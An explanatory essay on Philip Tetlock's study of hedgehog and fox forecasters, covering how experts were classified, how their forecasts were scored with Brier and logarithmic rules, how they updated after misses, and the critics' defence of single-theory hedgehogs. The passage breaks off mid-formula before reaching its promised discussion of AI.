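# Hedgehog and Fox Forecasting Styles: What Tetlock's Finding Shows, and What It Means for Reasoning About AI

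## What Tetlock measured

"Hedgehog" and "fox" are names for two styles of thinking. A hedgehog applies one big explanatory idea to many questions, while a fox combines many partial explanations and doubts each of them. The two words mark the ends of a continuous scale. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting and scoring political experts' predictions, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the foxes among them forecast better than the hedgehogs. He compared each expert's general style of thinking with the accuracy of that expert's forecasts, so his result does not show whether a particular theory was true or which method an expert used for a particular question.

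The names come from a surviving fragment of the Greek poet Archilochus, "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing". The philosopher Isaiah Berlin built an essay on it, *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, which appeared as a book in 1953. *Review of Isaiah Berlin, The Hedgehog and the Fox* (Berlin and Ivask, 1955) reproduces the essay's opening, where Berlin concedes that the line may mean only that the fox's cunning fails against the hedgehog's single defence. Berlin preferred to read it figuratively, as a division among "writers and thinkers, and, it may be, human beings in general". He counted Plato, Dante and Dostoyevsky as hedgehogs, because they related everything to one central vision, and Aristotle, Shakespeare and Joyce as foxes. The essay is mainly about Tolstoy, whom Berlin considered a fox who believed he ought to be a hedgehog. Berlin later said that he had meant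 the classification as a kind of game.

Berlin sorted authors into hedgehogs and foxes by reading them, and his categories had nothing to do with prediction. Tetlock applied them to forecasters. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock (2005), describes foxes as people who draw on an eclectic set of traditions and accept ambiguity and contradiction, and hedgehogs as people who work within one tradition and reach for formulaic solutions to ill-defined problems. Tetlock needed a way to sort living experts before he knew how their forecasts had turned out, and a way to score the forecasts that neither camp could dismiss as partisan.

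### The experts and their questions

Tetlock kept score because people rarely concede mistakes in political arguments. He was writing soon after the American invasion of Iraq, when no weapons of mass destruction had been found. Some supporters of the war said the weapons would still turn up. Others admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but called it the right mistake to make. Such a defence may be correct in any single case, so Tetlock asked a large number of experts a large number of questions and scored everyone by the same rules, hoping that the excuses peculiar to each case would cancel out. He set two tests of good judgment. The first is whether a person's beliefs match events, which the forecast scores measure. The second is whether those beliefs are consistent with one another and change with the evidence.

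Tetlock recruited 284 people from universities, government and think tanks who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) list economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, all of them anonymous volunteers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins notes that the typical participant held a doctorate and that participants averaged 12 years of experience in the field. The work began in 1984 and lasted at least twenty years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *No More Stupid Forecasts* (2011). Princeton University Press first published the results in 2005, and Tetlock updated the book for a new edition in 2017, which he discussed with the radio show Knowledge at Wharton.

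Accounts of the study differ by a factor of three on how many predictions it collected. Publishers Weekly's review of Dan Gardner's book *Future Babble* gives 27,450, and Gardner and Tetlock round the number to some 28,000. Other accounts give 82,361. The larger figure very probably counts every probability, and the smaller one every question that an expert answered. The standard question had three possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and three times 27,450 is 82,350, eleven short of the larger figure. This is an inference from arithmetic, but it is hard to explain so close a match any other way. On the smaller count, each expert answered an average of about 97 questions.

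In the standard question, Tetlock described a political or economic variable and offered three outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The three ratings were meant to add up to 10, so a 7 stood for a probability of 70%. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, paraphrases several more from the book's appendix, including whether defence spending would rise, fall or hold steady as a share of a country's budget, and whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon. The options never overlapped and together covered every possibility, so exactly one had to come true, and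 an expert could not later claim that something in between had happened.

Each expert made predictions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A specialist on the Soviet Union, for example, might also have had to forecast elections in Canada. Tetlock could compare the same person's forecasts as an expert and as a well-read outsider to see how much specialist knowledge helped. He could also test whether forecasting style mattered more inside or outside an expert's field.

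The forecasts covered periods of one to 25 years. Few of the longest ones had come due when *Expert Political Judgment* went to press, so its results are based on what Tetlock calls short-term forecasts, of one to two years, and long-term forecasts, mostly of three to five. Readers who take "long-term" in its ordinary sense will overestimate how far ahead the study tested forecasts.

Tetlock compared the experts with a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every option the same probability, such as one third for each of three outcomes. He called this forecaster the dart-throwing chimp. He also compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that extended the recent past into the future, and formal statistical models. The chimp is harder to beat than it sounds. Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard and the fixed options kept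 the chimp from giving absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Had Tetlock included questions with answers obvious to any informed person, the experts would have beaten chance by more. This problem does not affect the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, since both groups faced the same kind of question.

Tetlock's experts may not have put much effort into each forecast, which matters for the comparison between hedgehogs and foxes. Muehlhauser observes that the experts knew someone would check their answers, which should have encouraged care, but also that they would remain anonymous, so a bad forecast would not hurt their reputations. Collins suspects that they made many judgments quickly, since nobody builds a model for every item in a long survey. The scores therefore reflect quick estimates by knowledgeable people across a wide range of topics. The study could not test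 how the same people would have done after a month's work on one question, where a hedgehog might expect to do best.

### The style questionnaire

To place each expert between hedgehog and fox, Tetlock used a questionnaire of 13 statements. The blog *Overcoming Bias* printed all of them in *Quiz: Fox or Hedgehog?*, with Tetlock's weights rescaled to whole points. A respondent who agrees with a statement adds its points, and one who disagrees subtracts them. Totals run from −54, the pure hedgehog, to +54, the pure fox. Five of the thirteen give the flavour:

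| Statement (some shortened) | Points for agreeing |
|---|---|
| I place myself towards the fox end of Berlin's scale | +7 |
| I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways | −6 |
| We are close to simple, economical explanations of politics | −5 |
| After making up my mind I am still eager to hear another opinion | +5 |
| Politics is more like a cloud than like a clock | +4 |

The weights came from factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from the correlations among people's answers. Suppose respondents who dislike open-ended questions also tend to decide quickly and lose patience with people who waver. A single underlying dimension can then account for much of the pattern, and each statement's weight depends on how closely the answers to it follow that dimension. Adding up the weighted answers gives one number per person. Factor analysis shows which answers are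 correlated, but the name "fox" for what they have in common was Tetlock's interpretation, which the method cannot confirm.

Little of the full list concerns theories. Five statements deal with politics, scholarship or decision making: Berlin's animals, the simplicity of politics, clouds and clocks, whether scholars exaggerate the world's complexity, and whether people more often drop good ideas too soon or keep bad ones too long. The other eight deal with everyday habits of mind, such as liking clear rules at work, making important decisions quickly and seeing both sides of a conflict. These eight carry 30 of the 54 points on the blog's weights, and they closely resemble the statements psychologists use to measure need for closure, the wish to reach a definite answer quickly and avoid ambiguity. So a person who is quick to decide, likes order and dislikes ambiguity can score near the hedgehog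 end without holding any grand theory. Someone who applies one theory to everything can score in the middle if they enjoy an argument and decide slowly.

In the scale's most heavily weighted item, respondents classify themselves as hedgehogs or foxes. When Tetlock's experts answered it, no published result showed which type forecast better. Later tournaments reused the scale, and their respondents could have known about Tetlock's finding.

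The questionnaire records how people say they think in general, not how they arrived at 70% on a given election. A self-declared hedgehog asked about a country she had never studied may well have relied on how often governments there usually change, as a fox would. A fox may have answered a question on Soviet succession from one favourite theory. Over 97 questions such departures might average out, and a correlation between style and accuracy would survive them. But the correlation would be about people, so it could not establish that any particular forecast went wrong because someone derived it from a single theory.

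There is some evidence that the hedgehog and fox labels also matched differences in the forecasts themselves. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs, when explaining their predictions, were more likely to write "moreover" than "however", adding reasons on one side, while foxes often countered their own points with "although" and "but". Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Gardner and Tetlock describe the two groups as overlapping but statistically distinguishable, which is roughly what one would expect when a measure of temperament is used as a proxy for how people work.

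### How the scores work

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. To mark it, Tetlock needed rules for comparing probabilities with outcomes, and the basic one is the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which takes up old forecasts from the same project, give the standard illustration. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, whatever happens.

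Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces f. Her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so she does best by announcing p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If Tetlock had only counted how often each expert's favourite outcome came true, an expert who believed 60% would have lost nothing by announcing 100%.

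A bad Brier score can come from poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who knows that 30% of coups succeed, and says 30% about each one, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because her forecasts don't show which coups are more likely to succeed.

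Tetlock and colleagues use a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and that separates the two exactly. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that all the 10% forecasts sit together, all the 20% forecasts, and so on. Let N be the total number of forecasts, n the number in a group, f the probability stated in that group, o the share of events in the group that happened, and b the share that happened overall, known as the base rate. Then

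Brier = b(1 − b) + (1/N) Σ n(f − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − b)²

or, in words, base-rate variance plus calibration error minus discrimination. Base-rate variance depends only on the questions. It is largest when half the events happen and zero when all or none do, which is why nobody should compare Brier scores from two different sets of questions without checking it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between what a person said and what happened in each group. Discrimination measures how far the groups' outcomes spread out around the base rate.

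The stated probability f does not appear in the discrimination term, which measures how well a forecaster's groups separate events from non-events. Collins describes the perfect discriminator as someone who gives 1.0 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that does not. That person would get full marks for discrimination, but so would someone who said 60% for everything that happened and 40% for everything that did not. Someone who was wrong every time with complete confidence would also get full marks, because her groups would still separate events from non-events perfectly, and only the calibration term would penalize her errors.

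### A worked example

Two hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, about as many as Tetlock's average expert answered. Thirty of the events happen, so for both forecasters the base rate is 0.3 and the base-rate variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

The cautious forecaster gives a 40% chance to 50 events, 20 of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other 50, 10 of which happen. These frequencies match her probabilities, so her calibration error is zero. The frequency in each group is 0.1 from the base rate, so her discrimination is 0.1² = 0.010.

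The bold forecaster says 90% on 30 questions, and the event happens in 15 of them (50%). He says 10% on the other 70, and the event happens in 15 of those (about 21%). His calibration error is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.114², or 0.057. But the rates in his two groups are further apart than in hers, at 50% and 21% against 40% and 20%, and his discrimination is 0.017.

| | Base-rate variance | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
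|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.210 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Bold | 0.210 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.250 |
| Bold, with corrected probabilities | 0.210 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.193 |
| Says 30% to everything | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

The bold forecaster separates events from non-events better than the cautious one, but his score is worse. He scores the same as someone who says 50% to every question. The problem is only the probabilities he assigns to his groups. Changing his 90% forecasts to 50% and his 10% forecasts to 21% would lower his score to 0.193, the best in the table. Anyone with a record of his forecasts and their outcomes could make this correction on his next hundred questions, provided his habits stayed the same.

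According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs were much more likely than foxes to say "certain" and "impossible". A group of confident people can do worse on the Brier score because they understand the world less well, but they may also understand it as well as anyone and overstate what they know. Overstatement is easy to correct by discounting what they say, but that doesn't fix poor understanding. The total score doesn't show which problem they have, so it helps to look at calibration and discrimination separately, as Tetlock did.

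The gap between confident and cautious forecasters also depends partly on how heavily the chosen scoring rule penalizes confident errors. Tetlock and colleagues add a logarithmic score, which penalizes them more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that didn't happen scores 1.61, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.36. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite score, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. (In practice, Tetlock and colleagues avoid infinite scores by treating 0% as 1% and 100% as 99%.) In the example, the cautious forecaster averages 0.59 on the logarithmic score and the bold one averages 0.76. Saying 50% every time earns 0.69, so the bold forecaster, who matched that strategy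 on the Brier score, does worse than it on the logarithmic score.

Luck also affects calibration scores. If each of the 50 events the cautious forecaster put at 40% really had a 40% chance of happening, and the events were independent, anywhere from about 13 to 27 of them could easily have happened. Her calibration is perfect partly because the example's numbers were chosen so that exactly 20 did. A real expert with a record of this length will show some calibration error from chance alone, so one person's score is weak evidence about that person. Tetlock's comparison is stronger because it pools many experts at each end of the scale.

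Some published scores use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are equal, so the score doubles and runs from 0 to 2. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, used this version in the forecasting tournament it ran from 2011 to 2015, so AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses it too. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 on the scale used here and 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale, where the cautious and bold forecasters would score 0.40 and 0.50.

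## The case for foxes, the eclectic forecasters

Tetlock tested many possible reasons why some experts forecast better than others, and Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* summarizes the results. Education, years of experience, a university post and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. The content of an expert's beliefs explained little more. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, as did foreign policy realists, who put power first, and idealists, who put principle first. Tetlock found a weak effect on a scale from "doomsters" to "boomsters", who differ in their optimism about human potential. On these scales, moderates generally did somewhat better than people at either extreme.

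Of the many factors Tetlock tested, style of reasoning had the strongest correlation with accuracy. It was significant at the 1% level, meaning that if style and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation that large would occur by chance in less than one in a hundred studies. But testing enough factors will turn up a few that seem to matter by chance. The case for foxes therefore needs more than one correlation, and Tetlock also measured how the two groups reasoned and how they reacted when they were wrong.

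In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that the people who did well on Tetlock's short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their field. Luck is a poor explanation for that consistency. Later research also ranks credentials low. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters and sorts them into five groups, roughly in order of how closely they track skill. Measures of expertise come last. Thinking styles are one place higher, in a group with intelligence and personality, but below records of past accuracy and below what people do while forecasting, such as how often they update. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that all these relationships are correlations, so they may help an organiser choose forecasters without showing anyone how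 to become a better one.

### The scores

Overcoming Bias reproduces scores from the book on a composite measure of accuracy, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Formal statistical models, which the table omits, beat both foxes and hedgehogs.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, future included | 0.00 |
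| Random guessing (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, expansive version | −0.045 |

The base-rate rules set each outcome's probability to its observed frequency. Two of the three rules use only the recent past. Foxes beat even the third, which uses frequencies from the whole period, including years that had not yet happened when the experts answered. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and tied with one of the two rules based on the recent past.

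These scores are not Brier scores, but they can be compared with one another. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs is 0.04, four times the gap between experts in general and the chimp. The popular summary of Tetlock's book, that experts are hardly better than chance, reflects an average of foxes, who beat chance, and hedgehogs, who did worse than chance.

The best foxes' probabilities explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. These figures compare opposite extremes, so they exaggerate the gap between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog. If the share explained is the usual ratio, discrimination divided by base-rate variance, the two invented forecasters in the worked example would get about 5% (the cautious one) and 8% (the bold one). The best foxes did much better than either, but still left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

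Collins reports that foxes beat hedgehogs on both parts of the score, calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell which events are more likely to happen. The lead on discrimination is more informative, because discounting the hedgehogs' confident forecasts would correct only their calibration.

### When knowledge hurts

Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, as anyone would expect of experts, but hedgehogs did worse on the countries they had studied than on the ones they had not. When the two groups were pooled, forecasting inside one's own field made no difference to accuracy, and a reader who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that specialist knowledge is useless.

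The finding is also easy to misstate in the other direction. Only the hedgehogs' predictions became less reliable the more they knew about a subject, but The Scholar's Stage's *Foxes, Hedgehogs, and Forecasting* says this of forecasters in general.

Tetlock's explanation, given in the WNYC Studios radio interview *The Guessing Game*, is that hedgehogs use their knowledge very selectively, to justify more and more extreme predictions. For example, a Soviet specialist in 1988 might be convinced that the regime can never reform itself. She could cite decades of failed reforms, and each one would make her surer. If asked about Canada, she would have few facts to support an extreme prediction and would make an unremarkable guess, which is usually a decent forecast. The effect was greatest on longer-term questions, where LeCompte describes hedgehogs' record in their own fields as notably weak.

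Extreme opinions had a similar effect. Among hedgehogs, people with extreme political philosophies forecast far worse than moderates. Among foxes, extremism hardly mattered, and LeCompte even reports a slight advantage for the extremists. So strong convictions and deep knowledge did not ruin forecasts by themselves, but they did harm in people who also scored as hedgehogs. This is Tetlock's best reason for treating style as more than a stand-in for ideology.

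### Fame

The finding that famous experts forecast worse is the most quoted part of the study, but the evidence for it is weaker than the quotations suggest. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* repeats the claim from Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book that the better known and more often quoted experts are, the less reliable their guesses. Overcoming Bias describes a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy. It was the strongest in a group of background factors, but none of them reached statistical significance, so taken alone it could be noise. LeCompte reports a narrower link, between media prominence and overconfidence.

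Tetlock thinks broadcasters favor confident experts. He asked listeners of Knowledge at Wharton to imagine a producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years and has a story to go with it. The other sees both sources of instability and strong forces holding the country together, and thinks the most likely result is no great change. The producer will book the first. On this account confidence leads to fame, but the two would also be correlated if fame made people overconfident, perhaps because audiences reward them for certainty and seldom check their forecasts. Either way, the experts on screen are a poor sample of those available.

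### From one theory to too much confidence

Tetlock's hedgehogs each relied on one big idea, and some of those ideas must have been roughly right. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the hedgehogs included libertarians, socialists, and environmental doomsters and boomsters. Because their theories varied so much, he looked for the cause of their bad forecasts in how they used a theory. In his explanation, they extended it too far, argued for it one-sidedly, grew overconfident, and then failed to learn.

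The first argument for foxes is that hedgehogs apply their theories too widely. Tetlock describes low scorers as people who know one big thing and "aggressively extend the explanatory reach" of it, in a passage from his book that The Scholar's Stage quotes from Menand's review. The evidence is that hedgehogs, according to LeCompte, overestimated the probability of change more than foxes did, though forecasters in general made this error. Optimistic hedgehogs expected too much improvement, and pessimistic ones expected too much decline. A big political theory usually describes a force that pushes events in one direction, such as markets, nationalism or the decay of empires. Someone who reasons from that force alone leaves out whatever keeps conditions stable, and most conditions don't change much over a few years.

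A forecaster could catch this error by asking what might go the other way. To see who did, Tetlock needed a measure that did not depend on experts describing themselves, so he asked them to write a short answer to the question "Did the 20th century have to be as violent as it has been?" Coders rated each answer from 1 to 7 for what psychologists call integrative complexity. An answer scored 1 if it listed only causes pointing one way, for example by saying that nationalism and mass-produced weapons guaranteed disaster, and 3 if it named causes with opposite effects. It scored 5 if it tried to reconcile such causes, for example by observing that countries can start wars by being too tough or too soft, and 7 if it placed the whole problem in a wider frame.

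The coders did not know the hypothesis or who had written each answer, and their ratings agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experts with a high need for closure on the questionnaire wrote less complex answers. People can flatter themselves on a questionnaire, but they would find it hard to fake the structure of a paragraph without knowing what the coders are looking for. This test and the contrast between "moreover" and "however" in the experts' explanations of forecasts both support the claim that the two groups reason differently. But the essay question was about the past, so the answers cannot show that an expert skipped the counter-arguments on any particular forecast.

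Collins describes the resulting mistake in terms of probability. An expert's theory may be wrong, so a sound forecast has to allow for that:

P(event) = P(event if my theory is right) × P(my theory is right) + P(event if it is wrong) × P(it is wrong)

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory. The event she is forecasting has a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong, so her forecast should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 78%. If she ignores the possibility that the theory is wrong, she will say 90%. Tetlock found that nearly all the experts, including foxes, made this mistake. But it distorts a fox's forecast less, because he draws on several partial theories, and the rival views have already moved his estimate towards the middle. Tetlock suggests that foxes combine conflicting considerations in something like a weighted average, and the average of several people's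 forecasts is known to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

Overconfidence was common to the whole sample. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, the event happened about 70% of the time. A forecaster with that record has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25, the same score she would get by answering 50% to every question. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a post by Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports a worse result from a study in which Tetlock's questions included whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Both figures show overconfidence, but they came from different sets of questions and differ too much for either to be treated as a constant of expert judgment. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs were wrong more often than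 right when they were boldest.

### Revising beliefs after a miss

Overconfidence would matter less if experts corrected it when events went against them. Tetlock tested whether they did using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. Under the rule, the odds on a theory after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the event was if the theory was right than if it was wrong. Tetlock used the experts' own probabilities, so he could check whether they changed their beliefs as much as their earlier statements required without deciding whose theory was correct.

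After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. After a correct forecast, LeCompte reports, foxes changed theirs by 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 80%. Foxes thus underreacted about equally to being right and being wrong, while hedgehogs underreacted much more to being wrong.

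The effect builds up over time. Take the expert who is 80% sure of her theory and gives an event a 90% chance if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong. The event does not happen. The odds on her theory were 4 to 1, and the failure was seven times likelier if the theory was wrong (70% against 10%), so the odds should fall to 4 to 7, or 36%. Now suppose a second, independent question with the same probabilities comes out in her favour. If she updated at the average rates Tetlock found, her confidence would change like this:

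| Confidence in the theory | At the start | After one miss | After one miss and one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 80% | 36% | 63% |
| Fox | 80% | 54% | 69% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 85% |

The hedgehog ends up surer than she began after one wrong forecast and one right one, although the two results together count against her theory. Real experts don't face such neat pairs of questions, and the percentages are group averages. But an expert who updates in this lopsided way can become more convinced over a career of mixed results.

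Hedgehogs could reply, correctly, that some surprises are flukes and should not change anyone's mind much. But a forecaster who thinks flukes are likely should have allowed for them in her original forecast. An expert who says an event is 90% likely if her theory is right, but keeps the same confidence in the theory when the event doesn't happen, either did not mean the 90% or is protecting the theory.

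### How experts explained failure away

Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked what they thought about the failure. LeCompte lists seven defences. The examples below are invented answers from someone who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would strengthen its control within five years.

| Defence | What the expert might say |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I was assuming the economy would hold up." |
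| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have allowed for a thing like that." |
| It nearly happened | "The coup of August 1991 almost succeeded." |
| The timing was off | "The crackdown is still coming." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "You can't forecast this sort of thing." |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to overrate the hardliners than to be caught out." |
| Bad luck | "Long shots come in sometimes." |

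Experts did cite the coup. Others, who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last, said it might well have lasted without the accident of two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Tetlock heard the same kind of reasoning after the invasion of Iraq. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk he gave, experts said that things almost went their way instead of admitting that their theory was wrong.

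Any of these defences can be valid. The 1991 coup might have succeeded, and Tetlock does not treat every excuse as bias. The experts showed their bias in when they used these defences. Caplan points out that mistaken experts often called themselves almost right, while those who had been correct very rarely said they had been almost wrong. Yet if Soviet history depended on a few days in August 1991, the people who had predicted reform were lucky and should have said so. Hardly anyone excused a rival's mistake this way either. Mistaken experts also often said that politics cannot be forecast, though they had earlier attached high probabilities to their own forecasts.

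The experts who relied most on such defences tended to stay as confident as before, while those who rarely used them became less confident. Need for closure predicted who would use these defences. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable but the recent past, in which their own forecasts had failed, as a matter of chance. This let them credit their theories with explaining history without counting the recent failures against them.

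Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes, and people who believe they saw an event coming have no reason to revise their views.

### Where open-mindedness backfired

Tetlock found that scenario exercises did not improve his experts' forecasts, although they ought to help if hedgehogs fail because they ignore alternatives. In these exercises, which planners in business and government use, people work through several detailed futures before they commit to a forecast.

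Collins describes an exercise, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, in which experts judged whether Canada would break up. At first, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the answers into more specific stories, which combined separatist election results, the referendum, economic downturns and the level of acrimony, and the experts judged each one. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

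The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. People's totals exceed 1 because they judge each story separately, and imagining a story makes it seem more likely. Detail makes this worse because it makes a story easier to picture. "Quebec votes to leave after a recession and a bitter campaign" is easier to picture than "Quebec votes to leave", but it is less probable because more things have to happen. The errors are all overestimates, so they add up even when no single answer looks absurd. With eight stories, an excess of about seven percentage points on each would be enough to produce a total of 1.58, and about 14 points on each would produce 2.09. Foxes' totals were more inflated than hedgehogs' because foxes took each story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the ones that did not fit their theory.

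The usual remedy is to have people scale their probabilities to add up to 1, but this does not restore the original forecast. Suppose a fox starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. After the exercise, the probabilities he gives to stories of break-up total 0.94, and those he gives to stories of survival total 1.15. Dividing both by 2.09 gives break-up a 45% chance. Canada stayed together, so his Brier score on the question worsens from 0.04 to 0.20. LeCompte reports that probabilities inflate more for stories about change than for stories about the status quo, so the exercise leads people to overestimate change even more than they already did.

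After the adjustment, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, and the hedgehogs' scores did not change. When shown that their probabilities made no sense, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the ones the exercise had given them. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it comes from an artificial task with many prompts. Exercises about the past did help experts remember their original probabilities more accurately, by having them reconsider the conditions at the time of the forecast. But on questions about the future, hedgehogs were less likely to accept improbable forecasts because of the same stubbornness that kept them from learning after a forecast failed.

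## The case for hedgehogs, the one-theory forecasters

Hedgehogs were unharmed by the scenario exercise because they dismissed stories that did not fit their theory. Their defenders think this kind of commitment has other advantages, which Tetlock's scoring missed. Tetlock addressed several of their arguments himself in a chapter called "The Hedgehogs Strike Back". The journal *Critical Review* published an essay on the book by Bryan Caplan in 2007 and a symposium in 2010, to which Tetlock replied. In July 2011 Gardner and Tetlock debated the economists John Cochrane and Robin Hanson and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita on Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute.

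### Forecasting the effects of a policy

In Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, Cochrane argues that Tetlock's questions didn't test what theories are good for. Tetlock's experts gave unconditional forecasts, such as the chance that growth would exceed 3.25%. Economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a given step. Examples include how much GDP would rise if Congress passed a trillion-dollar stimulus, and how many people would buy health insurance if insurers had to charge the sick and the healthy the same price.

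Past correlations are often enough for an unconditional forecast. The yield curve, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term bonds, is a good signal of coming recessions, and a forecaster can use it without knowing why it works. But a government that forced the curve into a healthier shape would not prevent a recession by doing so, because the curve signals recessions rather than causing them. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a theory of what causes what.

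Cochrane concedes that such a theory does little to improve unconditional forecasts. Large models of the economy's structure predict no better than simple correlations, because unpredictable shocks are much larger than the effects the models describe. Suppose a tax cut adds half a percentage point to growth, while other shocks typically move growth by two points in either direction. An economist who knows the tax cut's exact effect will typically miss next year's growth by 2 points, and one who ignores it will miss by 2.06. Their forecasting scores will be almost the same, but only the first can say whether the tax cut is worth its cost.

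Some sound theories imply that forecasts will fail. If depositors knew that a bank run would start tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today. So a correct theory of bank runs can't predict the date of the next one, and an economist who gets the date wrong has not refuted the theory.

Cochrane's main example is Milton Friedman's 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Many economists then thought that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting somewhat higher inflation, and the statistics of earlier years seemed to support them. Friedman reasoned that inflation creates jobs only while people don't expect it. Once workers and firms expect prices to rise by 5% a year, they build that into wages and contracts, and unemployment returns to its earlier level. With continued inflation, the country would therefore end up with both inflation and unemployment,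 which economists call stagflation, as the United States did in the 1970s.

Cochrane says Friedman derived this from one set of principles and ignored the computer models and correlations of the day. A forecaster who had averaged all the available evidence would have given weight to a correlation that was about to break down. Friedman also chose not to publish quarterly inflation forecasts. Cochrane thinks good hedgehogs keep to a few principles because they know that nobody has the detailed answers. Tetlock's hedgehogs had to answer many questions far from their favourite theory, but they were free to give cautious probabilities on those.

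Friedman's success shows that one theory was right about one important question, which is compatible with Tetlock's finding that people who rely on one theory forecast worse on average. Cochrane also picked the example with hindsight, and he doesn't count the conditional forecasts that hedgehogs got wrong. He himself mentions several foreign policy failures, such as the belief that a country's people would welcome an invasion. Even in economics, he claims only that experts know the direction of many effects, and he says their size is much harder to predict.

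Replying in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock agree that Cochrane's hypothesis deserves a test, but they doubt it is true and expect the test to be difficult. Nobody can score a forecast about a policy unless a government adopts the policy as the expert meant it. Governments usually adopt something similar but not identical, so if the predicted outcome doesn't appear, the expert can say that this was not the policy she had in mind. Tetlock's experts had already used that excuse for their ordinary forecasts.

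They also cite two findings that raise doubts. Experts predicted changes of policy or regime, the usual conditions in such forecasts, no better than they predicted economic or military outcomes. Experts also overrate detailed combinations of events, as they did in the Quebec exercise.

Neither doubt quite meets Cochrane's claim. The chance that a policy is adopted and an outcome follows is

P(policy and outcome) = P(policy) × P(outcome if policy)

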